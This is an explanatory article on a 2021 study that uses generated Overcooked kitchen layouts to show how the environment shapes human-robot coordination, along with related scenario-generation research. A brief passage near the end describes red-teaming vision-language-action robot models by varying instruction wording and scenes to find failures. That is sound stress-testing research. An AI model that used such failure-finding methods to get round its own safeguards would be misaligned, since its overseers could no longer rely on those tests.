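# How the layout shapes human-AI coordination: the Overcooked study by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues

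## The claim, the game and the players

*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* is a paper by Matthew Fontaine, Ya-Chuan Hsu, Yulun Zhang, Bryon Tjanaka and Stefanos Nikolaidis of the University of Southern California. It appeared in July 2021 in the proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, an academic conference. Fontaine and his colleagues argue that changing the environment can significantly change how a person and a robot work together on a shared task, even when the robot runs the same algorithm.

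The study uses kitchens from Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve meals together. Each kitchen is a grid of tiles, and its layout (the paper calls it an "environment") is the arrangement of floor, counters, dispensers, pots, serving points and starting positions. The paper's web page shows the same robot working with the same simulated human in two kitchens. In the first, which has a broad open floor, the partners split the work equally. In the second, the human does all of it. Both partners follow the same rules of behavior in both kitchens.

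Most earlier research on human-robot teamwork tried to improve the robot's model of what the human wants and the plans built on that model. Researchers then measured how well the team performed in whatever room they had set up. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of his group's work, illustrates the danger of this approach with an imagined case. A robot arm helps someone steam vegetables. The user empties the boiling water into a sink near the stove, the robot puts the pot back on the stove, and the team does this consistently well in a user study. The robot then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user is distracted and forgets to empty the pot. The robot lifts it, reaches for the distant stove, hits the torque limit of its joints and drops the pot of boiling water.

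The accident needs both the long reach and the forgotten water. A study with attentive users in one convenient kitchen would probably have missed that combination, so Nikolaidis wants a more systematic method. Tests with real people can cover only a few environments and kinds of behavior, and simulating every combination takes too much computing time. His group therefore has a computer search for the revealing cases, and the 2021 paper does this with kitchens.

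### The game

The study's simulator comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), who built a simplified Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they knew of no existing test game designed to make coordination hard. Its only objects are onions, dishes and soups. At each time step, a player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or "interacts" with the tile in front, for instance by taking an onion from a dispenser or putting one in a pot. Three onions fill a pot, which then cooks for 20 steps. A player must fetch a dish, put the soup on it and carry it to a serving point, which earns the team 20 points. The dispensers never run out, so the team can keep making soup until time is up.

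Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, most of them to make one kind of coordination difficult. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the players easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate kitchen. One player has a long walk to the onions and the other has a long walk to the serving point, so a good team lets each player do the part that is quick from their side. Coordination Ring is a narrow, looped corridor where the players must travel between opposite corners without colliding. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither player can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a larger loop where passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around.

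*MARS-RA* (2026), a paper on dividing credit among cooperating agents, still uses these five kitchens, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls them the "standard" Overcooked layouts.

Carroll and colleagues used the layouts to compare three AI partners, pairing each of 60 people recruited online with one of them. One partner had trained with copies of itself (self-play), another with a small population of other AI agents, and the third with a model of human play. The third partner scored higher than the other two in three of the layouts and about level with the better of them in the remaining two.

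Fontaine and colleagues instead keep the robot's algorithm fixed and vary the kitchen. They do not compare rival algorithms, so their results cannot show which algorithm is best, or whether different kitchens would have changed the rankings in other studies.

Their version of the task is also shorter. The team must deliver two soups as quickly as it can in a kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles. Each soup still takes three onions, but cooking takes 10 steps, and the simulation stops after 100 steps. A complete run therefore involves six onions, two dishes and two deliveries.

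### Workload and fluency

There are few items to handle, so it is easy to count who did what. The workload difference is the robot's count minus the human's, calculated separately for onions, plates and orders. If the robot handles four onions and the human two, the difference in onions is +2. If the human delivers both soups, the difference in orders is −2. A difference of +1 or −1 in orders means that the team failed to finish, since only one soup was delivered. Zero can mean either that each partner delivered one soup or that neither delivered any.

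Fontaine and colleagues give two reasons for watching the workload. Too much or too little work can impair a person's performance and awareness of their surroundings, and in earlier experiments, people's workload affected their opinion of the robot as a teammate.

Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, defines team fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronized team. The 2021 study measures fluency in two ways. Concurrent motion is the percentage of total task time in which both partners are active at once, so a 60-step run with both active for 45 steps scores 75%. Time stuck is the number of steps at which both players have kept the same position and orientation for two steps in a row.

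It is less certain that people experience high concurrent motion as fluent teamwork. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, report that Hoffman found no significant correlation between the two when people watched a simulated team. They then filmed a real robot arm working with a person and showed 51 online participants three videos, in which concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task. On seven of eight statements about the team, the evidence favoured no difference between the videos. Agreement with the eighth, that the team worked fluently together, rose with strong statistical support. But the time both partners stood idle fell across the same videos, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A "high team fluency" kitchen in the 2021 study is best understood as one where both partners keep moving.

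### Partners who need not guess

In the simplest team in the study, both players follow a single plan, which a planner from Carroll and colleagues works out before the first step. The planner first computes and stores the best pair of routes for every combination of starting points and destinations. It then treats "get an onion" or "serve the soup" as a single move, uses the stored routes to calculate how long each move takes, and runs A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path, to find the quickest sequence of moves for the pair. The result is only near-optimal, because the planner doesn't account for which way the players are facing and leaves out the option of putting things on counters. Since both players follow the same plan, neither can misread the other, so if one ends up doing all the work, the kitchen layout is the reason.

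The other teams have no script. Their simulated human is myopic. It uses fixed rules to select the most urgent subtask from the current state of the kitchen, then carries it out, without planning the next subtask or accounting for the robot. Fontaine and colleagues took this model from earlier work and found that it performed adequately most of the time when users chose their actions quickly. If the two players block each other, both act at random until they are free.

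One of the robots that works with this human always knows which subtask the human is pursuing. It serves as a benchmark, since a robot in a real kitchen would not have that information. In one experiment, the researchers looked for kitchens where the ordinary robot, which has to infer the subtask, falls furthest behind the informed one. A large gap suggests that the ordinary robot has trouble inferring the subtask, because a kitchen where everything is just far apart slows both robots. This experiment is the closest the study comes to comparing algorithms, and its purpose is to find weaknesses in one of them.

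### The robot that has to infer

The ordinary robot is a QMDP robot. The name comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), a problem in which the decision-maker can see the full state of the world. The robot's problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) because it can't see the human's current subtask. POMDPs are generally intractable to solve exactly, and QMDP is a shortcut that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling explored in 1995.

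Each time the human completes a subtask, the robot lists every subtask the human could feasibly do next and gives each the same probability. After each human action, it raises the probability of the subtasks that the action brought the human closer to, as measured by the cost of the stored routes. The robot then chooses whichever of its own possible subtasks has the lowest expected cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pot holds two onions and the human, whose hands are empty, may be about to fetch either an onion or a dish. The robot initially assigns each goal a probability of 50%. The human then takes one step toward the onions and away from the dishes. This step has a probability of 0.6 if the human wants an onion and 0.2 if the human wants a dish. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and divides each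 result by their total, 0.40. "Fetch an onion" rises to 75% and "fetch a dish" falls to 25%. A second step in the same direction would change these to 90% and 10%.

The robot now has to choose a subtask. The next table, also invented, shows how many time steps it takes to finish the job for each pairing of subtasks. The partners finish sooner when they fetch different things, because doubling up is wasteful.

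| Robot's choice | Cost if human wants an onion | Cost if human wants a dish | Expected cost at 50/50 | Expected cost at 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a dish | 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Fetch an onion | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |

Before the human moved, the choice was a toss-up. After one step the robot should go for the dish, at 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 20 = 14. In general, with *b*(*g*) for the probability that the human is pursuing subtask *g*, the expected cost of a robot subtask *a* is

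Q(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) × Q(*g*, *a*), summed over every *g*,

where Q(*g*, *a*) is the cost when the robot does *a* now and acts perfectly afterward, knowing *g*.

The shortcut is that QMDP calculates every entry in the table as if the robot will know the human's subtask for certain from the next step on, whatever it does now. So the robot never has a reason to find out. Suppose a two-step detour would take it to a spot where the human's reaction would reveal the subtask. A full POMDP planner would weigh the two extra steps against the wasted trips that the knowledge might save. QMDP counts the detour only as two lost steps, because it assumes the robot will get the knowledge anyway. The robot does learn from what the human happens to do, but it never acts just to learn more.

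How much this matters depends on the task. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell used QMDP to help people steer a robot arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), which the 2021 study cites for the method. They argued that a user's commands reveal the goal without prompting, and that a robot that kept probing its user for answers would be frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) acknowledges that the method does poorly where gathering information is necessary. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption "strong" and "crude".

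In Overcooked, as with the robot arm, the human keeps making moves. But a person steering the arm is giving it commands, while the person in the kitchen is only walking around, sometimes because the robot is in the way. The robot can mistake a step back to get out of a jam for a step toward whatever is behind the person.

The robot's model of its partner is also wrong in other ways. It expects the human to choose each new subtask at random from the feasible ones, although the simulated human follows fixed priorities. When it evaluates routes, it assumes that both players move optimally toward their destinations, although this human ignores the robot. It cannot plan to pass items over a counter, because Fontaine and colleagues left that out to keep the calculation fast enough for live play. These errors may waste a step or two on an open floor, but they can stop the team altogether in a narrow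 corridor with one way out.

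## How the study generates layouts

Kitchens that expose these errors are hard to find by chance. The study's grid has 150 tiles, and each can hold one of eight things: floor, counter, pot, onion dispenser, dish dispenser, serving point, the human or the robot. There are therefore 8^150 (about 2.9 × 10^135) possible grids. Almost none of them is a usable kitchen, because a grid filled at random would contain about 19 humans and 19 robots instead of one of each.

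Fontaine and colleagues therefore generate layouts in three steps. A neural network generates a kitchen in the style of human designers, a repair program makes it playable, and a search algorithm uses the results of simulated games to choose what the network generates next.

### The draft

The network comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks. The generator turns lists of random numbers into grids. The discriminator receives both these grids and human-made ones and estimates which are human-made. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so the generated grids come to resemble the human-made ones.

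The researchers built 77 example kitchens by hand, based on levels from the commercial games *Overcooked* and *Overcooked 2*. They then mirrored each kitchen horizontally, vertically and both ways, which brought the total to 308. Training took about two hours.

The trained generator turns 32 numbers into a kitchen layout, so the search only has to adjust those numbers instead of choosing 150 tiles. But most of the draft layouts are unplayable. The generator learns what kitchens look like but doesn't learn firm rules about what a kitchen needs, so a draft may have two robots, no pot, or a pot that nobody can reach.

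### The repair

The repair program is a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some of the unknowns required to be whole numbers. Each tile has eight 0-or-1 variables, one for each thing it could hold, and they must add up to 1 so that the tile holds exactly one thing.

Reachability is harder to write as an equation, so the program treats it as a flow problem. The flow starts at the human's tile and moves between neighboring tiles. The robot's tile, and every floor tile, dispenser, pot and serving point, must receive one unit. Flow can enter a counter, pot, dispenser or serving point but can't leave it, so a layout with a pot walled in by counters breaks the rule because no flow reaches the pot.

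Each layout must also have a closed border and exactly one human and one robot. It must contain one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points, with no more than six of these objects in total. The upper limits keep the robot's planning fast enough.

The reachability rule treats the robot's tile as passable, although the human cannot walk through the robot. If the whole floor were a single line of tiles, the program could approve a kitchen in which the two players can never get past each other. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the rule was sufficient in practice for large kitchens.

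Many kitchens satisfy all these rules, and the program picks the one closest to the draft, counting 1 for each tile it moves an object and 20 for each object it deletes. Here is a simplified, invented example, with the draft on the left and the repair on the right. C is a counter, O the onion dispenser, P the pot, D the dish dispenser, S the serving point, H the human, R the robot and a dot is floor.

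```
C O C C P         C O C P C
C H . . C         C H . . C
C . . R C         C . . R C
C C C S C         C D C S C
```

The draft has its pot in an unreachable corner and no dish dispenser. Moving the pot one tile to the left and moving the displaced counter into the corner each add a penalty of 1. The new dish dispenser has to replace an existing tile, so the program deletes one counter, which adds a penalty of 20. The total is 22, and no playable version has a lower total. Because the penalty for deletion is so high, the program rearranges the tiles the GAN generated wherever it can. At full size, the same calculation has 8,850 variables and 3,570 constraints.

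### The score and the archive

The simulated partners now play in the repaired kitchen, and the search gives the kitchen a score of up to five digits. The first digit is the number of orders delivered. The next two are the time steps left after the second delivery, and the last two are the steps left after the first. If the team delivers its soups at steps 20 and 60 of the 100 available, it has 40 steps left after the second delivery and 80 after the first, so the score is 24,080. A team that delivered at steps 50 and 59 would score higher, at 24,150, because finishing one step sooner outweighs delivering the first soup 30 steps later.

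The search later rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. When the goal is to find failures, the search instead uses the gap between the informed robot and the QMDP robot.

Quality diversity search looks for a good kitchen of every kind, whereas a search for high scores alone would produce many versions of the same convenient kitchen. The researchers define the kinds by choosing which behaviors to measure, such as the differences between the players' workloads in onions, plates and orders. The archive is a grid with one cell for each combination of these measurements.

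Suppose the robot handled two more onions than the human in the kitchen that scored 24,080, and the partners split the plates and orders equally. That kitchen goes into the cell (+2, 0, 0). If the partners later produce the same split in another kitchen but deliver the soups at steps 20 and 50, that kitchen scores 25,080 and replaces the first, an improvement of 1,000. A kitchen that scored 23,000 with the same split would be discarded. A kitchen with that score and a split of (−6, −2, −2), where the human does everything, would be kept if that cell were empty.

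In teams without a script, blocked partners move at random, so the researchers ran 50 trials per kitchen for these teams and took the median of each measure. An average could mislead, because if the robot did all the work in half of the trials and none in the other half, the average would put the kitchen among those with an even workload.

Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites (CMA-ME) chooses the next 32 numbers. It maintains five bell-shaped probability distributions over the generator's inputs and draws the inputs for new kitchens from each in turn. After 37 draws from one distribution, CMA-ME ranks the kitchens that changed the archive. Those that filled an empty cell come first, then those that beat an existing kitchen, in order of improvement. The distribution then shifts toward the inputs behind the top-ranked kitchens and stretches in the directions that produced them. If none of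 the 37 changed the archive, CMA-ME restarts the distribution from a kitchen chosen at random from the archive.

### Against simpler methods

Random search uses the same GAN, repair program and archive but draws the 32 numbers at random. In one run of 10,000 kitchens with the two fluency measures, it filled 563 cells, while CMA-ME filled 624. Fontaine and colleagues then ran each method five times, and CMA-ME again covered more of the archive, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013).

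The 11% advantage is modest and smaller than the group had found with levels for *Super Mario Bros.* Much of the variety evidently comes from the GAN and the repairs. But the kitchens that random search tends to miss include those with narrow corridors leading to dead ends, and a study of poor coordination needs these kitchens. The gap was also more visible after 50,000 kitchens; in a search of 10,000, each of the five distributions gets only about 54 updates.

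Leaving out the GAN has a more obvious effect. When the researchers filled grids at random and repaired them, the kitchens were playable but cluttered. They also searched over the tiles directly, replacing 20 at a time and repairing the result. The two kitchens they show from this search have empty rooms and lack the partial symmetry of human designs. These comparisons are made by eye because the study has no numerical measure of realism.

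Archive-based search had a much larger advantage in an earlier project, which varied the simulated person as well as the scene. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested Javdani and colleagues' system for helping people steer a robot arm, here with a joystick. They used MAP-Elites, a simpler relative of CMA-ME that makes small random changes to scenarios already in the archive. MAP-Elites filled 62.8% of the archive when the measures were the distance between two bottles and the user's apparent rationality. Random search filled 22.3%, and an optimizer that looked only for the worst failures filled 24.8%.

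Random search did badly because evenly spread inputs don't produce evenly spread behavior. The search could add an error at five points in the simulated user's path, and a single error was often enough to make the user look irrational. Random search therefore hardly ever produced nearly perfect users.

In one of the failures, such a user steered almost perfectly toward the farther of two bottles standing one behind the other, but the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which dropped when the arm came close to any bottle. As the arm passed the near bottle, the robot inferred with high confidence that this was the goal, and its movement canceled out the user's weakening commands. Removing the drop in cost solved the problem. A user could also have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would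 have had to work against the robot's movement. The researchers reproduced some of the generated scenarios with a real arm and joystick.

### Cheaper tests

A search of 10,000 kitchens, with 50 trials each, requires 500,000 simulated games. Each Overcooked search took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors.

The group predicted most of the results instead of simulating every layout. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to estimate how often an agent would visit each tile of a layout, and to use that estimate to predict the layout's score and measures. The search uses these predictions to fill a provisional archive. The researchers then simulate only a sample of the archived layouts, add the simulated results to the final archive and retrain the network on them. If the search has exploited an error in the network,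 the simulation reveals it and retraining can correct it. They demonstrated the method on mazes and Mario levels, and Nikolaidis reports in his 2024 review that the group also applied it to Overcooked.

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, extended it to robot arms working with people. They reused the joystick task and added one in which a person labels three packages while the robot stamps them. The two can't work on the same package at once, so the robot has to guess where the person is going and choose another package. For this task they ran separate searches with two pairs of measures. The table gives the total score of all scenarios in the archive after 10,000 simulations. A higher total means more failures, worse ones, or both. Totals are comparable only within a column.

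| Search method | Joystick task | Packages: spacing and wrong guesses | Packages: robot's path and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, using its gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| Predictor, without gradients | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE (successor to CMA-ME) | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

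The gradients show how to change a scenario to raise its predicted score, but they did not help consistently. In the last column, neither version of the predictor was significantly better than MAP-Elites. Running the predictor also takes time, so it saved time overall in the package task, where a simulation takes a couple of minutes, but not in the joystick task, where it takes seconds. When Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the person's speed and rationality in the package task, CMA-MAE without a predictor did as well as the better of the two versions with one. They suggest that varying these traits makes the person's path much harder to predict.

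They then recreated four of the failures with a real arm, while a person copied the simulated human's movements. In one, the person had finished package 1 and the robot package 3. The robot estimated that the person was more likely to go to one of packages 1 and 3 than to package 2. If the person did go to 1 or 3, the robot's own best choice was package 2. So it set off for package 2, where the person was also going, and had to travel back to package 1. In another, the robot correctly predicted where the person would go, but its straight path between the two work areas brought the arm close to its joint limits, and it had to stop and plan a new route.

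This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator if someone moves in a particular way. It doesn't show how often people move that way, and the researchers note that a study with people moving freely would need a very large number of participants to catch failures this rare. During development, the search also exposed bugs in the group's own software, including errors in the simulator's model of the robot arm.

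### Measures, scenes and people

When CMA-ME searches for failures, it can leave a promising area too early because it follows improvements in score. Nikolaidis gives the example of a cell whose occupant scores 0.3. A new scenario scores 99, an improvement of 98.7, so the search moves toward it. The next scores 100, an improvement of only 1, so the search is likely to leave the area even though it has found a higher score. If every failed run gets the same score, the search can run out of improvements to follow.

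CMA-MAE, the successor to CMA-ME, compares each new scenario's score with a threshold that rises gradually. If five scenarios in a row score 100 in the same cell, CMA-ME counts them as improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If CMA-MAE's threshold moves halfway to the new score each time, it counts them as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays in the area longer.

A more basic limit is that people have to choose the measures and write the rules for repairs. The joystick study measured the distance between the bottles, but the failure depended on their alignment, which nobody had thought to measure. Adding measures quickly becomes impractical because each one multiplies the number of cells. With 100 divisions per measure, two measures give 10,000 cells and five give 10 billion.

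Two recent papers address the size of the archive. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) replaces the separate thresholds with a neural network that estimates them smoothly across all the measures, which can be images or text. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses no grid of cells.

The group has also applied its searches to vision-language-action models, which control robots directly from camera images and written instructions. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*. They give the example of a robot that might follow the instruction "push coke can" but fail when the same request is worded elaborately.

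Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, varied the scene, including the positions of objects, the camera and the lighting. Their method still uses a repair program and an archive, but instead of using measures chosen by people, it sorts scenes by the activity they produce inside the robot's model at the start of the task, compressed to two numbers. Researchers therefore don't have to guess in advance which features matter, but a position in the archive no longer has a plain meaning such as "the robot handled two more onions".

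Zhao and colleagues also used the results for training, as Nikolaidis had proposed in 2024. They retrained each model on its own occasional successes in the difficult scenes. Average success across the ordinary tasks and three sets of difficult scenes rose from 67% to 81% for the model π0.5, and from 61% to 79% and from 52% to 56% for two other models. All three got 2 to 7 percentage points worse at the ordinary tasks. These robots work alone, however, so the experiments don't show how to simulate a realistic partner.

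Nikolaidis lists the realism of scenes and human models among the open problems. For scenes, he suggests replacing the GAN with diffusion models, the type of network many image generators use. For human models, he proposes learning compact descriptions of human strategies and searching over those.

The simulated human in the 2021 study reacts even to things behind its back. In a later kitchen study from the group, *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025) made the simulated human more realistic by giving it a 120-degree field of view and a memory of where it last saw things. A robot that took this into account would walk beside the human for three steps to show that it was carrying an onion, while a robot that assumed the human saw everything put the onion down unnoticed. In tests with people, the planner that accounted for the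 field of view reduced interruptions and redundant actions. Hsu and colleagues designed the layouts to resemble common household kitchens rather than generating them.

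## What the same robot did in different layouts

Fontaine and colleagues ran four experiments with simulated players, each producing an archive of kitchens. In three, they searched for kitchens where the team finished quickly, and in the fourth, for kitchens where the QMDP robot did badly. They then tested how much the archives depended on a predictable partner, and had real people play in 12 of the kitchens.

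### With a shared plan

In the first experiment, both players followed a joint plan, and the archive sorted kitchens by who handled the onions, plates and orders. At one extreme the robot did everything, and at the other the human did. The kitchens at both extremes have the same shape. The onion dispenser, dish dispenser, pot and serving point line a narrow corridor, and one player is inside it. Here is a simplified, invented kitchen of this kind, with the same letters as the earlier example:

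```
C O P D S C C C
C H . . . . R C
C C C C C C . C
C C C C C C C C
```

The human can cook and serve a soup without going more than three tiles from where they start. The robot could come in to help, but it would soon be in the way because the players can't pass each other. In the kitchens from the archive, the best plan was for the player in the corridor to do all the work.

An uneven workload therefore doesn't prove poor coordination, because one of these players could help most by staying out of the way.

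In the kitchens with an even split, both players could easily reach everything. The objects stood right next to each other, as they tend to when a search favors speed, because short walks save time. The plan had settled who would go where before the first step, so the two players could work around the same few tiles without colliding.

### Without a plan

The second experiment used the QMDP robot and the myopic human, and again rewarded speed. This time, the compact rows of objects made it harder for the players to work together. In one kitchen with everything side by side, whichever player reached the leftmost onion dispenser first blocked the other's path and did the whole job alone.

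In another kitchen, the starting positions determined who did what. The robot began next to the onion dispenser and just above the pot, so it put in all the onions. The human went around to the other side of the pot and delivered the soup. This division of work was unplanned but sensible, even though the archive records it as a very uneven split of the onions.

The work came out even in kitchens where each player started close to a pot. Here is another invented sketch:

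```
C O P C C P O C
C H . . . . R C
C . . . . . . C
C C D C C S C C
```

In kitchens where each player can make a soup alone, it matters little if the robot guesses wrong about what the human will do next. Fontaine and colleagues report high performance and no delays from poor coordination in these kitchens, but the players had very little to coordinate. An even workload there mostly shows that the players could work in parallel, and a much worse robot might have achieved it too.

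### Where the robot loses most

In the third experiment, Fontaine and colleagues searched for kitchens where the QMDP robot fell furthest behind the robot that always knows the human's subtask. They describe two failures in detail.

In the first, the pot holds two onions. The robot adds the third in the same time step as the human picks up another onion, which now has no empty pot to go in. The human's rules don't cover this situation properly, so it walks to the pot by default and waits there, in the robot's path. Only a player with a dish can take out the soup, but the human is holding an onion and the robot can't get past.

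A real person would put the onion on a counter or step aside. The fault is in the simulated human, although the researchers designed the comparison to expose weaknesses in the robot. The informed robot plays with the same simulated human, so it presumably avoids the problem because its different choices change the timing. A programmer would be unlikely to notice a gap in the rules that matters only when two events happen in the same time step.

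The other failure does come from the robot. The two players meet in a narrow corridor in front of an onion dispenser. The human needs to get out to fetch a dish, but the robot is in the way. Since neither can move forward, both start to act at random, and the human happens to step back toward the onions. The robot infers that the human wants an onion and doesn't need to get past, so it doesn't back out, and the human still can't reach the dishes.

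With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, one random step toward the onions cancels out the evidence from one deliberate step toward the dishes. A second random step makes the robot 75% confident in the wrong answer. On an open floor this would hardly matter, because the human could walk around the robot, and the human's next few steps would correct the mistake. In the corridor, the human can't take those steps until the robot moves.

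Carroll and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier. They gave a planner a learned model of how people play. This improved the team's score when the partner behaved exactly as the model predicted, but when the partner behaved differently, the planner got stuck in loops and the team could do much worse.

### Waiting in corridors

The fourth experiment used the same players, but the archive sorted kitchens by how much the players moved at the same time and how long they were stuck. The most fluent kitchens had two pots and two onion dispensers within easy reach. The least fluent had long corridors, where one player had to wait for the other to come out. In one of these kitchens, the human, which always ignores the robot, headed for the onion dispenser, while the robot wrongly assumed that the human would give way.

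Nikolaidis describes a similar pair of kitchens in his review. In the low-fluency kitchen, all the objects are next to one player in a narrow corridor, and that player blocks the other's access. He points out that nobody programmed the search to look for corridors. The GAN had learned them from the human-made kitchens, and the search found that they produced the target behavior.

This search also rewarded speed, so the low-fluency kitchens in the archive are the fastest it found with that much waiting. They were still slower than the fluent ones because the players spent more time waiting.

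### A less predictable partner

The archives describe how one simulated human behaves, but real people are less consistent. Fontaine and colleagues therefore made the simulated human sometimes choose a random action instead of following its usual rules. They replayed every kitchen from the QMDP robot's two workload archives and 100 random kitchens from the fluency archive.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each kitchen's new measurements with its original place in the archive. A value of 1 means the kitchens stayed in the same order, for instance from the one where the robot handled the most onions to the one where the human did. A value near 0 means the old order doesn't help predict the new one. The columns show how often the human acted at random.

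| Archive and measure | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High performance: onions | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| High performance: plates | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| High performance: orders | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Largest loss: onions | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Largest loss: plates | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Largest loss: orders | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
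| Fluency: concurrent motion | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Fluency: time stuck | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The correlations in the 0% column are below 1 because blocked players still move at random, so even the original pair doesn't play exactly the same way twice. For orders in the high-performance archive, replaying the same kitchens without added noise gives a correlation of 0.66. The added noise accounts only for the further drop from there, to 0.39 when one action in ten is random.

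The split of onion work was the most stable measure in both workload archives. Fontaine and colleagues explain that in the most extreme kitchens, where one player handled all six onions, that player consistently blocked the other from the dispenser. A few stray steps don't change who is blocking it. The split of deliveries is less stable because there are only two in a run, so a short delay at the wrong moment can change who makes half of them.

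All the correlations in the table are statistically significant, but a significant correlation can still be weak. With a correlation of 0.08, a kitchen's place in the archive barely helps predict who will deliver the soup. At 5% or 10% noise, most of the correlations are between 0.5 and 0.8, so the archives are still a rough guide.

It's less clear what level of noise represents a real person. People make deliberate choices that the simulated human never makes, such as waiting for the robot to pass, and random noise imitates those choices poorly.

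### The user study

Fontaine and colleagues recruited 27 people from the local community, aged 20 to 30 and averaging about 24. Participants joined the experimenter on a video call and controlled the human player with a keyboard. After two practice sessions to learn the controls and a third with the robot, each person played all 12 kitchens in random order, with instructions to finish as quickly as possible. The study took about 20 minutes and paid $8. The robot ran the same QMDP algorithm throughout.

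The researchers chose three kitchens of each of four types: even workload, uneven workload, high fluency and low fluency. They took the even and uneven workload kitchens from the archive of the robot's largest losses, because coordination was harder there. On the project's web page, Fontaine and colleagues say the three even kitchens have a large open area, with a separate workspace for each player. The three uneven kitchens each have one cramped workspace that the robot struggles to enter, so the simulated human does all the work.

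For each participant, the researchers averaged each measure over the three kitchens of a type. For workload, they used the size of the difference between the two players, regardless of who had done more. They compared the types with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the participants' differences between types by size and checks whether they are mostly in the same direction.

The split of onions was significantly more uneven in the uneven kitchens (z = 3.968, p < 0.001), and so was the split of orders (z = 2.568, p = 0.01). The split of plates did not differ significantly, and Fontaine and colleagues don't explain why. The small number of plates can't be the whole explanation, because there are just as few orders. The result for orders is the weakest of the significant results. It would remain significant after a standard correction for the three workload tests, but it falls right at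 the cutoff if the correction covers all five tests in the study.

Concurrent motion gave the clearest result. All 27 participants had more of it, on average, in the three high-fluency kitchens than in the three low-fluency ones. This follows from the test result (z = 4.541, p < 0.001), because 4.541 is the largest z the test can produce with 27 people, and it occurs only when every difference is in the same direction.

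Time stuck did not differ significantly. Fontaine and colleagues explain that participants resolved jams quickly by giving way to the robot. In the simulation, by contrast, the human never yields on purpose, so only a random move can free the pair. Both failures described above depend on a human who won't get out of the way, so they would probably be shorter with a real person. But even when people give way, one player still has to wait while the other leaves the corridor, which may be why concurrent motion differed consistently even though time stuck did not.

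The web page goes further and concludes that real people behaved like the simulated human in each kitchen. The tests don't support this, because they compare averages over groups of three kitchens, and the time people spent stuck did not follow the simulation. In the page's videos of one user playing the six workload kitchens, the work is divided as it was in the simulation. The user and the robot share it in the even kitchens, and the user does nearly all of it in the others.

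Afterward, the researchers asked participants what had affected the collaboration and what had made some kitchens harder. Most blamed long, narrow paths, especially where there was no other route. A few mentioned the distance between objects. Others named the openness of the space, the number of pots and the positions of the stove, onions and serving point.

They had mixed opinions of the robot. Some complained that it blocked their way or started on the same task they were doing. One noticed that it didn't know how to pass items across a counter. Another was pleased that it stood aside in a narrow path and took this as a sign that it was trying to help. The robot, which has no notion of politeness, follows routes that the planner calculated for both players together, and those routes may sometimes include waiting for the other player to pass.

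### How far the results reach

The user study gives good evidence that people share work differently with the same robot in different kitchens, but much weaker evidence about how large the differences usually are. The researchers chose kitchens from opposite ends of their archives, where any effect should be easiest to see. Even a random draw from an archive wouldn't represent ordinary kitchens, because the archive holds one kitchen for each kind of behavior, however rare. The GAN was also trained on video game levels, which weren't designed to make cooking convenient.

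The small number of kitchens limits the findings as much as the small number of participants does. The tests show that the results would probably hold for other people like these 27, but with only three kitchens of each type, they can't show that another three corridor kitchens would give the same result.

The study also did not pair people with a second robot, such as the informed one from the simulations, so its results don't rule out that some of the kitchens are awkward for any two players. In the first experiment, for example, a corridor left one partner with all the work even when both followed a shared plan.

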